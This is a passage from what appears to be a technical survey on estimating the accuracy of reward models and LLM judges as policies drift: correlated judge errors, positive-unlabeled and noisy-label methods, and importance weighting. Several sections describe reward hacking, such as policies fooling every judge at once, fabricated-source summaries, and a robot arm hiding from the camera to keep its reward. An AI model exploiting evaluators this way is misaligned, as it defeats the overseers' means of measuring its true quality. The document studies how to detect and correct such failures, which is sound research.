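$$\mathcal{L} = E[A(x)] - \sum_j q_j \big[(M_1)_{jj} + (M_2)_{jj} + (M_3)_{jj}\big].$$

Independence makes it possible to find the matrices without labels, because the average of a product becomes a product of averages within each label. For two views,

$$E[h_1(x,i)\,h_2(x,k)] = \sum_j q_j\,(M_1)_{ij}\,(M_2)_{kj}.$$

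Unlabeled data supply the left side. Similar equations hold for single views and for all three together. Solving these moment equations gives the matrices and the label shares, so the class prior no longer has to be an input. Two views don't provide enough equations for an exact answer. The amount of data needed grows with the number of labels but not with the size of the model, though it becomes enormous if the views hardly depend on the label.

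Swapping two labels throughout leaves every observable average unchanged, so the equations can't determine which label is which. Steinhardt and Liang therefore choose the arrangement with the lowest risk and call that risk the optimistic risk. It equals the true risk as long as the model's predictions still agree with the correct labels on average, which they may not after heavy policy drift. The frozen predictor in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* fell to 37% accuracy. If three judges all fell that far, with independent errors, the method would estimate their accuracy at 63%.

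To test the method, Steinhardt and Liang built images by interleaving the pixels of three different pictures of the same digit, which guaranteed three independent views. They trained a classifier on normal images and tested it on images with increasingly distorted brightness. The estimated risk stayed close to the true risk. They also retrained the classifier by minimizing the estimated risk. Under mild distortion, the retrained classifier did worse than the original, but under heavy distortion it did about as well as a classifier trained on labeled examples of the distorted images. The calculation therefore works when the three-view assumption holds, but real data may not satisfy that assumption, which Steinhardt and Liang call the most restrictive part of their framework.

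### An example with three judges

Suppose three judges choose the better response in each pair, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% and independent errors. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs. The first and third agree on 66%, and the second and third on 62%.

Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, describe a short formula that recovers the accuracies. Let $a_i$ be twice judge $i$'s accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Let $c_{ij}$ be twice the agreement rate of judges $i$ and $j$ minus 1. Independence implies $c_{ij} = a_i a_j$, and therefore

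$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8.$$

This is an accuracy of 90%, which is correct. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two judges. Taking the negative square root would give 10%, 20% and 30% because of the same reversed-label problem.

If all three judges make the same mistake on 20% of pairs and behave as before on the rest, the first judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. But the shared mistakes count as agreement, so the agreement rates rise to about 79%, 73% and 70%, and the formula gives the first judge an estimated accuracy of 91%, slightly higher than before.

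The votes would look exactly the same if the judges were all *right* on that 20% of pairs, provided the better response is equally likely to come first or second.

| Judge | Accuracy the formula reports | True accuracy if the shared answers are wrong | True accuracy if the shared answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 72% | 92% |
| Second | 85% | 64% | 84% |
| Third | 78% | 56% | 76% |

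A fourth judge would give six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies. In this example, those rates are enough to detect that the judges aren't independent, but not to tell whether they are right when they all agree.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this for scores. Each judge's score is the true quality plus an error. If a response's quality were higher by any amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. Without outside evidence or a further assumption, scores and disagreements between judges therefore cannot reveal an error that all judges share.

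### Do real judges err independently?

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can easily make the same mistakes. If the labelers favored a confident tone, every model can learn to favor it, and if the data lack some kind of response, none of the models has been trained on it. Using separate comparisons helps only partly. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models built on the same pretrained model are less diverse than they could be, even when their preference data don't overlap, and that combining them fails when they make similar errors.

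A common way to measure dependence is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

In an audit by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The audit may overstate how much the models' errors depend on each other, because it measured quality with another learned model, and noise in that model's scores looks the same as an error shared by all four reward models.

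Some measurements on language-model judges don't have this weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 preference pairs with known answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.44, which made the panel about as informative as two independent judges. The paper also tested the judges on whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that had each been labeled by 100 people. Their unanimous answers to these questions were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Only a small part of this gap arose because some questions were hard for all the judges. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method (1979), which estimates each judge's error rates from votes alone by assuming that the judges err independently. On the main dataset it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly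 less often than a majority vote, at 72.0%.

More accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models that share a developer or a base architecture, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that, on preference pairs, ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

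If we assume the three frontier judges are equally accurate, the three-view formula would give about 97% with those figures, instead of 92%. On a set of safety comparisons, where the judges' average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60, it would give about 91%. The example with 20% shared mistakes is therefore plausible.

Hossain and colleagues found a promising combination in frontier and open-weight judges, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the method needs three judges, so at least two must come from the same group. For example, one frontier judge might have 89% accuracy and two open-weight judges 66%, the averages for their groups. The open-weight judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.20, which raises $c_{23}$ in the denominator, and the formula would give only about 77% for the frontier judge. Dependence can also bias the estimate upward.

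Statisticians have tried to relax the assumption of independence. Steinhardt and Liang allow views that are independent only within subclasses of a label, such as different ways of writing a 4, but the views' outputs must then be rich enough to tell the subclasses apart. Chen and colleagues take the median of the estimates from many different trios of judges, which works if dependent pairs are rare enough. But every pair of Kohli's nine judges was positively correlated, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.60. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) model the dependence between each pair of judges. In their example with three judges, assuming independence leads to near-certainty in the wrong answer, even though the assumed accuracies are correct. Their method improved on the classical methods for judging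 relevance, toxicity and summaries. It is still subject to the limit that Afrin and Shihab proved, so it must rely on its model of how judges behave to interpret unanimous votes.

Developers could measure the judges' shared errors on old labeled outputs and correct for them, but those measurements may not apply to the new policy. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on its input, so rates measured on one agent cannot in general be assumed to hold for another. Policy training probably also makes the judges' errors more dependent on one another, because a policy that maximizes their average score gains much more from fooling all of them than from fooling one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a related risk that policies and judges converge on shared blind spots as they adapt to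 each other.

### Weaker warning signs

Developers may not need an exact accuracy. A signal that something has gone wrong could be enough to pause training or request human labels.

Disagreement is the best supported of these signals, but by itself it proves only a minimum for the judges' combined error rate. When two judges choose different responses, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 26% of pairs, their error rates must add up to at least 26%, however correlated their errors are. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds an alarm on this kind of logic. The alarm gives no false positives, but it can't identify the faulty judge, and agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right. In the shared-mistake example, the first two judges disagree on 21% of pairs, but their error rates add up to 64%.

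Disagreement can also help locate errors. *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models that agree on familiar data often disagree after the policy has shifted. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts and compared their average prediction with labels from a language model. Accuracy was 92.0% on the tenth of pairs with the least disagreement and 59.4% on the tenth with the most. But a randomly chosen error had higher disagreement than a randomly chosen correct prediction only 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

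Disagreement did worse as a measure of drift in the same experiments. Formenti and colleagues trained two policies against each other, one to produce responses that caused disagreement and the other to produce responses that resisted it. Average disagreement was almost three times as high on the trained policies' outputs as on the original policies' outputs (0.0139 against 0.0051), but the share of pairs ranked wrongly was lower (19.4% against 34.3%). Ordinary training has a different goal, so disagreement may track accuracy better there. Still, a rise in disagreement from one policy to the next doesn't establish that accuracy has fallen.

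The spread of raw scores is harder to interpret. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that the variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. A gap of 2 between two responses' scores means an 88% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. However, only gaps affect a model's preferences, so some of the spread may come from each model adding a different constant to all its scores, which isn't an error. Comparing gaps instead of raw scores removes these constants, but an error that all ten models share still produces no spread.

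Distance from the reference policy, usually measured by KL divergence, can be computed without a second judge. But it measures how much the outputs have changed, not whether the change affects the reward model's accuracy. A policy that switches from British to American spelling moves far from the reference without getting better or worse, while a small shift toward one flattering phrase could exploit a serious flaw in the reward model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a difference in distribution doesn't by itself establish failure.

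Even when the reward model's accuracy on the old outputs is known, distance from those outputs isn't enough to guarantee a limit on the loss of true reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that no function of pairwise error and one measure of divergence can bound this loss across all problems. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted relates distance to quality, but they needed a gold reward model's scores to find its coefficients.

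## Do these estimators work for reward models?

Several groups have applied the positive-unlabeled and noisy-label formulas to reward learning, and most report a better reward model than with ordinary training. They tested on simulated robots, simulated user feedback, and comparisons with deliberately flipped labels. None of their results shows whether such an estimate stays accurate as a language model's outputs drift. The reasons for doubt come mostly from the formulas, which depend on properties of the data that change during policy training.

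### Reward learning for simulated robots

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) trained robot policies on a learned reward function. The function scores camera images of the robot's situation, or state, and only some states have labels. As the policy changes, the robot reaches unlabeled states. Where the function overestimates their value, training steers the policy toward them.

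Their remedy is a second network, a classifier that predicts where the reward function is reliable. The labeled states serve as known positives, because the reward function's error there is easy to check. The robot's own experience is the unlabeled sample, a mixture of reliable and unreliable states. Xu and Denil train the classifier with the non-negative formula of Kiryo and colleagues, and the policy then receives

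$$\hat r(s) = \begin{cases} r(s) & \text{if } D(s) > 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r(s)$ is the learned reward for state $s$ and $D(s)$ is the classifier's output. For comparison, they also trained a classifier that treats all of the robot's experience as negative. That classifier overfits to the labeled examples and withholds reward from good behavior too.

The three tasks were making a two-legged figure walk, lifting an object with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another. On walking, every version with a reliability classifier did well, while a plain reward function and an ensemble of plain reward functions did not. On lifting, only the non-negative version matched a policy trained on the true reward. On stacking, the non-negative version reached the best possible performance, while the version that treated experience as negative stalled and then got worse. The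 plain reward function was easy to exploit. In the lifting task, the arm could drop the object, move out of the camera's view and still collect a high reward. The classifier cut off that reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view.

This is good evidence that a positive-unlabeled estimator can help while a policy is changing. But the method adds no new information to the reward function, and good behavior unlike anything in the labeled data may also get a reward of zero. The method also requires zero to be a low reward. Xu and Denil's formula assumes that rewards are never negative, whereas scores fitted to comparisons have no natural zero point. If most of a language model's responses score below zero, setting unreliable scores to zero would favor the unreliable responses. A developer could use a very low score instead, but the method would then work much like a KL penalty, keeping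 the policy near the labeled data.

Xu and Denil point out that the class prior should rise as the policy improves, so a fixed value is not strictly correct. They still used a fixed value, which they chose by trial, and 0.5 worked best on the lifting task. In a companion experiment on imitating an expert, the classifier labeled everything a failure when the value was low and everything a success when it was high.

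In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) used the same formula on recorded robot data. Expert demonstrations were the positives, and recordings of mixed quality were the unlabeled sample. They set the class prior to 0.5 throughout, although they report that only about a quarter of the episodes in their four block-moving tasks succeeded. The resulting policies still earned 20–100% more reward than policies that imitated the recordings directly. The formula applies to single moments, not whole episodes, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable, but the method evidently works with a rough guess of the prior. The recordings didn't change during training, so the true share stayed constant.

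### Learning from clicks and copies

Products built on language models constantly collect a kind of positive-unlabeled data. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't may have liked it too.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method for such data called ImplicitRM. It divides responses into four groups:

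| Group | User likes the response | User acts on that opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copied |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Not copied |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Not copied |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Not copied |

One network estimates the probability $Y$ that the user likes a response, and another estimates the probability $T$ that the user acts. A copy then has probability $YT$, and the probability that the user liked a response without copying it is

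$$\frac{Y(1-T)}{1-YT}.$$

If 60% of users would like a response and half of those users act, the probability that a user who didn't act would like it is 0.3/0.7 = 43%. If 90% of them act, the probability is only 13%. The reward model trains on these probabilities as partial labels, and the method recomputes them during training.

Wang and colleagues measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. $R^2$ is 0 for a model that always predicts the average label and 1 for a perfect model.

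| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat uncopied responses as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Non-negative positive-unlabeled | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

On HelpSteer, a set of answers rated for helpfulness, the 2017 formula alone accounts for about five-sixths of the improvement. Most of the benefit there comes from no longer treating missing feedback as dislike.

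Wang and colleagues simulated the users in these experiments. They converted dataset ratings into good and bad labels, then drew an action for each response, with probability 1 for a good response and 0.5 for a bad one. They then randomly adjusted how many good responses showed positive feedback. As described, this makes the copied responses a random sample of the good ones, as the older formula assumes. Real users copy facts more readily than conversation, and ImplicitRM is supposed to correct for that difference, but the simulation contains little of it.

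A deeper problem is that copies reveal only the product $YT$. A 30% copy rate could mean that all users like the response and 30% of them copy it, or that only 30% like it and all of those users copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that their training loss is unbiased when the group probabilities are correct, but the method gets those probabilities from the two networks it is training.

A wrong split can also persist. Suppose the networks initially estimate that 100% of people like the response. The formula then labels every uncopied case as liked, so the average label is 100% and the estimate stays the same. If they start from 60%, the labels average 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43 = 60%, so that estimate stays the same too. More copies of the same kind can't show which estimate is right. The good results must therefore depend partly on the networks' structure or on the features they started from, which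 came from an existing reward model.

Wang and colleagues also trained language models with these reward models. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.926 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when trained with ImplicitRM, and 0.838 when trained with the version that treats silence as dislike. But training lasted only 20 steps, and they didn't report the reward models' accuracy as the language models' outputs changed.

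*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, deals with feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes, which is noisy and also selective, because people tend to respond when they feel strongly. The method corrects the loss for wrong labels, then weights each example by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that a user gives feedback on that response. If users rate 50% of terrible answers and 10% of adequate ones, for example, weights of 2 and 10 correct for the difference. They report safety gains of 49.2% on one benchmark and 32.7% on HarmBench. Even with perfect propensities, these weights recover only the mix of responses that the product showed its users, and a later policy produces a different mix.

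### Comparisons with wrong labels

A developer may have a label for every pair and know that some are wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that annotators pick the wrong response at a rate $\eta$. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and $a = \eta/(1-\eta)$, their loss for a reward model is

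$$-\log \frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}.$$

With $\eta = 0$ this is the ordinary loss. With $\eta = 0.2$ it never exceeds 1.39, however strongly the scores contradict the label, so a few wrong labels can't dominate training. "Unbiased" has a looser meaning here than in risk estimation. The loss fits a model of noisy choices, and with the right $\eta$ and enough data it leads to the reward model that clean labels would have given, even though its average over noisy labels does not equal the ordinary loss on clean ones.

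Nobody can observe $\eta$ directly, so Wang and colleagues tune $a$ by trial. They prove that setting $a$ too high is harmless, but the proof assumes that without noise everyone would choose the same response. Suppose people's true preferences split 70–30 and the developer assumes 40% noise. The model of noisy choices can then predict at most a 60% majority, so training keeps widening the score gap to get closer to 70%. The ranking stays right, but the scores come to imply that everyone prefers the same response.

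In a test of the loss, each reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared the pick with the language model's default output. On Reddit summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter model and 40% of labels deliberately flipped, the pick won 77.5% of the time when the reward model was trained with this loss and 69.1% with ordinary training. With no added flips, the figures were 82.8% and 79.4%. All 20 responses came from a fixed model, so the test involved no policy drift.

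Drift could turn the loss's main strength into a weakness. Suppose the reward model scores a new kind of response 5 points too high relative to a better one, and a person correctly labels the pair. With $\eta = 0.2$, that label changes the scores only about 2% as much as it would under the ordinary loss. The loss cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that contradicts a confident mistake.

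A single noise rate is also unrealistic. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a tool to flag suspicious labels in five preference datasets, and the share flagged ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%. Some flagged labels may reflect honest disagreement. But if 47.8% of the labels were wrong, the standard correction would divide by 0.044 and magnify sampling errors more than twentyfold. Their method drops examples that conflict with similar ones, and it comes with an upper bound on the clean risk instead of an unbiased estimate.

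Noise also varies within a dataset, since mistakes are more common on close calls. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate noise rate for each response. They note that these rates generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone, so they reserve 5% of the training data as clean labels. On HelpSteer with simulated noise, $R^2$ was 0.343 with individual rates, 0.100 with one shared rate, and −0.187 with no correction, which is worse than always predicting the average.

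### When the class prior moves

For reward models that judge responses one at a time, policy drift makes the class prior wrong. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on a language model, but its size follows from the positive-unlabeled formula. Let $q$ be the true share of good responses and $\hat q$ the assumed one. The prior multiplies only the two averages over known good responses, so

$$\text{estimated risk} - \text{true risk} = (\hat q - q)\big(E_+[\ell_+] - E_+[\ell_-]\big).$$

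Suppose the share of good responses was 0.3 when training began and is now 0.7, but the developer still uses 0.3. The reward model rejects 20% of good responses, so the two averages are 0.2 and 0.8. The formula overstates the error by (−0.4) × (−0.6) = 0.24. If the reward model also accepts 10% of bad responses, its true error is 17%, so the estimate is 41%.

A developer who only monitors the reward model would get a false alarm. Training on the estimate is worse, because the old prior can give a bad reward model a lower estimated error than a perfect one. A perfect reward model accepts exactly the 70% of outputs that are good. With the old prior of 30%, the formula counts 40 of those 70 points as mistakes, so the estimated error is 40%. A reward model that rejects everything has an estimated error of 30%, although its true error is 70%. This reversal happens whenever the assumed share of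 good outputs is less than half the true share. The non-negative correction doesn't help, because neither estimate is below zero.

If the policy gets worse, as it does late in overoptimization, the estimator errs in the other direction and understates the reward model's error. Suppose the developer assumes that the share of good responses is 0.5, but the true share has fallen to 0.2. For a reward model with the same error rates as before, the true error is 12% and the raw estimate is −6%. With the floor at zero, training may also fail to penalize the reward model for accepting bad responses. A reward model that accepts every good response and three-eighths of the bad ones has an estimated error of zero. The estimated error is therefore lowest when the policy has started to exploit the reward model.

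Some experiments come close to testing this. Kiryo and colleagues tried priors that were wrong by up to 20%, but using 0.3 in place of 0.7 is an error of 57%. Żołna and colleagues doubled the data for four simulated control tasks by adding episodes from poor policies, but kept the assumed prior at 0.5. By their definition of a good episode, this cut the good share of the unlabeled data from roughly 18% to 9%. Performance rose by 10% on one task, barely changed on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. The extra episodes also gave the policy more bad examples, so the wrong prior may not explain the losses. In addition, the data changed only once, before training, whereas a drifting policy changes the data continually.

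The usual methods for re-estimating the prior from current outputs compare known good responses with the unlabeled sample. They work only if the known good responses still resemble the good ones the policy now produces.

### When good and bad responses both change

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) presents a method for learning when the known positives no longer resemble the current ones. The method needs labeled positives from the old population, unlabeled samples from both the old and new populations, and the class prior of each. It also needs the negatives to look the same in both populations.

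The method first trains a classifier on the old data and uses its output to weight the old unlabeled items by how likely they are to be negative, so that the weighted items stand in for a sample of negatives. Because negatives haven't changed, the method can subtract their contribution from the new unlabeled data, and the remainder describes the new positives. The old and new positives may have nothing in common. One of the paper's examples is spam filtering, with spam as the positive class. Spammers keep changing their messages, while ordinary email changes slowly.

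For a reward model with good responses as positives, the method would allow good responses to change completely but require bad ones to stay the same. A policy that exploits the reward model violates this requirement by producing new kinds of bad response. Suppose 30% of the new outputs are bad, half of them of a familiar kind and half a new exploit, such as confident summaries of sources that don't exist. A perfect reward model rejects all the bad responses and gets an estimated error of zero. A reward model that accepts every exploit and rejects an equal number of good responses also rejects 30% of the outputs, including all the familiar bad ones, so its estimated error is zero too, even though its true error is 30%.

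If new exploits changed the bad responses but the good responses kept the same distribution, a developer could use ordinary positive-unlabeled learning, however large the change. This would require old examples of good responses, a fresh unlabeled sample, and knowledge of the new class prior. But the purpose of training a policy is to change its good responses as well. Hammoudeh and Lowd state that when both classes shift arbitrarily, learning is impossible without additional data or assumptions.

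### Two checkpoints as two unlabeled sets

Saved versions of a policy, called checkpoints, look like a free source of the two unlabeled sets that the method of Lu and colleagues requires. If 30% of an early checkpoint's responses are good and 70% of a later one's are, the formulas for the two classes become

$$f_+ = 1.75\,f_{\text{late}} - 0.75\,f_{\text{early}}, \qquad f_- = 1.75\,f_{\text{early}} - 0.75\,f_{\text{late}}.$$

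These formulas treat every difference between the checkpoints as a difference in quality. Suppose training has also made bulleted lists more common, from 40% of responses to 60%, and that at each checkpoint lists are as common among bad responses as among good ones. A classifier that accepts any response with a list would appear to accept 1.75 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 75% of good responses and 25% of bad ones. Its estimated error on the later checkpoint's outputs would be 25%, but its true error would be 46%, because it accepts 60% of both good and bad responses. The mistake would not show up in the unlabeled data, since 25% is a plausible error rate.

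Choosing checkpoints closer together would reduce the differences in style, but it would also bring the priors closer and make the estimate noisier, because the formulas divide by the difference between the priors. With priors of 50% and 52%, they would divide by 0.02. The priors would have to come from human judgments of outputs from each checkpoint.

The experiments of Lu and colleagues don't resolve these algebraic objections, because none of them used successive versions of a language model. The idea might still work for a narrow task where training changes little besides how often the policy succeeds, but preference training usually changes style, length and content together.

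### Why pairs have no missing class

Most reward models learn from comparisons, so they don't need the positive-unlabeled approach, which is meant for data without labeled negatives. If a pair counts as positive when its first response is better, every labeled comparison provides both a positive and a negative, because swapping the two responses reverses the label. When the data includes both orders, the class prior is exactly one half, however the policy drifts.

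The same symmetry makes noise easier to handle. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* frames reward modeling as binary classification and shows that noise with different error rates for the two classes can be treated as symmetric. That makes sense if the order of a pair is arbitrary, since swapping the responses also swaps the error rates.

Unlabeled pairs therefore don't supply the missing class, and they add no information for estimating accuracy. When the formula treats both orders of a pair as negative, exactly one counts as a mistake, whichever response has the higher score. So the unlabeled average is one half for every reward model without ties, and the formula returns the error rate on the old labeled pairs.

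The logarithmic loss does use something from unlabeled pairs. If $g$ is the first response's score minus the second's, the loss is

$$\log\big(2\cosh(g/2)\big) - \frac{g}{2} \;\text{ if the first is better,} \qquad \log\big(2\cosh(g/2)\big) + \frac{g}{2} \;\text{ if the second is,}$$

where $\cosh(x) = (e^x + e^{-x})/2$. The first term depends only on the size of the gap, so new outputs reveal it exactly. For a gap of 1 it is 0.81, midway between the losses for a right and a wrong ranking, and only a judgment of the pair can say which loss applies.

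In the positive-unlabeled formula, the new pairs supply the first term and the old labeled pairs supply the second:

$$\text{estimated loss} = E_{\text{new}}\big[\log(2\cosh(g/2))\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E_{\text{old}}[\Delta].$$

If the two sets of pairs come from the same distribution, this is a valid estimate. After drift, training can lower the estimate by widening the gaps on old pairs and shrinking them on new ones. A reward model with a gap of 10 on every old pair and 0 on every new pair would have an estimated loss of 0.69 − 5 = −4.31. The non-negative correction would raise that to almost zero, the value for a perfect reward model, even though this model gives both responses in every new pair the same score.

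## Can old preference labels be reweighted to fit new outputs?

If people's judgments stay the same, old comparisons remain correct when the policy changes, but their mix becomes outdated, with too many pairs of the kind the policy used to produce and too few of the kind it produces now. Importance weighting corrects the mix by making some pairs count more than others in training. Statisticians have used it against covariate shift since a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Ackermann and colleagues applied it to reward models and called the result Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling.

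Suppose 90% of the old pairs compare short summaries and 10% compare long ones, and the current policy has reversed these shares. Each short pair should then count 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 times, and each long pair 0.9/0.1 = 9 times. If the reward model ranks 5% of short pairs and 30% of long pairs wrongly, its error on the old data is 7.5%. Reweighting gives its error on the new mix without any new labels: 0.9 × 0.11 × 5% + 0.1 × 9 × 30% = 27.5%.

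### The weight of a comparison

An example's importance weight is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that produced the labeled pairs and $\pi_i$ the current one. For a comparison in which a person preferred $a_w$ to $a_l$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{P(s)\,\pi_i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid s)\,P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s)}{P(s)\,\pi_1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid s)\,P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid s)}.$$

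The probability of the human choice appears in both lines of the fraction and cancels, and so does the probability of the prompt. The reward model then trains on the usual loss, multiplied by the weight:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{current}}(\theta) = E_{\text{old}}\big[-w \,\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(s,a_w) - R_\theta(s,a_l)\big)\big].$$

A developer computes the weights from the probabilities that both language models assign to the old responses, so the method needs no new outputs, labeled or unlabeled.

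The choice probabilities cancel out of the weight only under covariate shift, where the responses change but people still judge the same responses the same way. If those judgments have changed, the weight must also include the ratio of new to old choice probabilities, which can only be estimated with new labels. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* lists such changes among the shifts a deployed model may face.

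### What the weights guarantee

If the reward model is misspecified, ordinary training approaches the best parameters for the old policy's outputs, not the current ones, as the data grow. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the error carries over into policy training, because each policy update relies on the reward model's scores. Training the policy for longer doesn't correct this error.

Weighted training aims at the right target. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on $N$ old comparisons, and $\theta^*$ the best parameters for the current policy's outputs. If no loss exceeds $C$ and no weight exceeds $W$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

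$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{current}}(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}^{\text{current}}(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}.$$

$\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the reward model can fit random noise in $N$ examples. Both terms shrink toward zero as $N$ grows, so the weighted estimate is consistent. Ackermann and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee the policy will become optimal.

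Both terms are also proportional to the largest weight. If that weight is 10, keeping the second term as small as it would be without weights requires 100 times as many comparisons. With the 278,496 comparisons used in the main experiments, the second term alone exceeds $C$ at 95% confidence once the largest weight passes about 194. The bound is then uninformative, because no loss can exceed $C$.

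### Why exact weights fail for text

Language models easily produce weights far above 194. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes multiply. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each of a response's 100 tokens by 0.05 nats, making each token about 5% more likely. The whole response is then $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as before. If the other response in the pair has changed in the same way, the pair's weight is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

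A few such pairs can outweigh all the others. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, then by a standard formula the 278,496 comparisons are worth about as much as 34 unweighted ones. This spread corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.25 nats per response, and real training goes much further. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on summaries in which the gold score under ordinary training peaked at a divergence of about 100. At that divergence, exact weights would leave almost no usable data.

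Two common remedies accept some bias in return for less variance. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 1$ the correction is complete, and with $\eta = 0$ every pair counts equally, as in ordinary training. Relative weighting replaces the old distribution in the denominator with a mixture of old and new:

$$w_\alpha = \frac{P_{\text{new}}}{\alpha P_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{new}}} = \frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}.$$

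$w_\alpha$ stays below $1/(1-\alpha)$ however large $w$ becomes. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the limit is 10, so a pair with $w = 22{,}000$ gets a weight $w_\alpha$ of about 10.

Ackermann and colleagues used both flattening and relative weighting in their language-model experiments, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.001$. Flattening alone reduces a weight of 22,000 to about 1.01. Adding relative weighting reduces it to 1.002, the maximum for any pair. Weights can move further from 1 when the policy has become much less likely to produce a pair's responses. If both responses are 50 tokens long and each token's log-probability has fallen by 2 nats, the pair's weight falls to 0.82. The weights in these experiments could therefore barely emphasize relevant comparisons, and could at most play down some irrelevant ones.

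Ackermann and colleagues suggest that $\eta = 0.001$ roughly amounts to averaging the change over the tokens of a response, but averaging over a pair of 106-token responses would take an exponent of about 0.005, nearly five times as large. The error bound's guarantee doesn't cover $\eta = 0.001$, because it applies to exact weights. With an exponent this close to zero, even unlimited data would lead to nearly the same reward model as ordinary training.

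### The experiments

The method works in rounds. The first round is standard RLHF, in which the policy trains on 100,000 generated responses. Each later round starts by computing new weights for the old preference pairs and retraining the reward model on the reweighted pairs. The reference policy in the KL penalty also changes from the original policy to the current one, because the new reward model should be accurate near the current policy. The value network, which predicts the scores a policy can expect, is reset.

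An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the pairs and later measured how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response. The policies were small open Pythia and Qwen models, and the tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests.

| Task and policy | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
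| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

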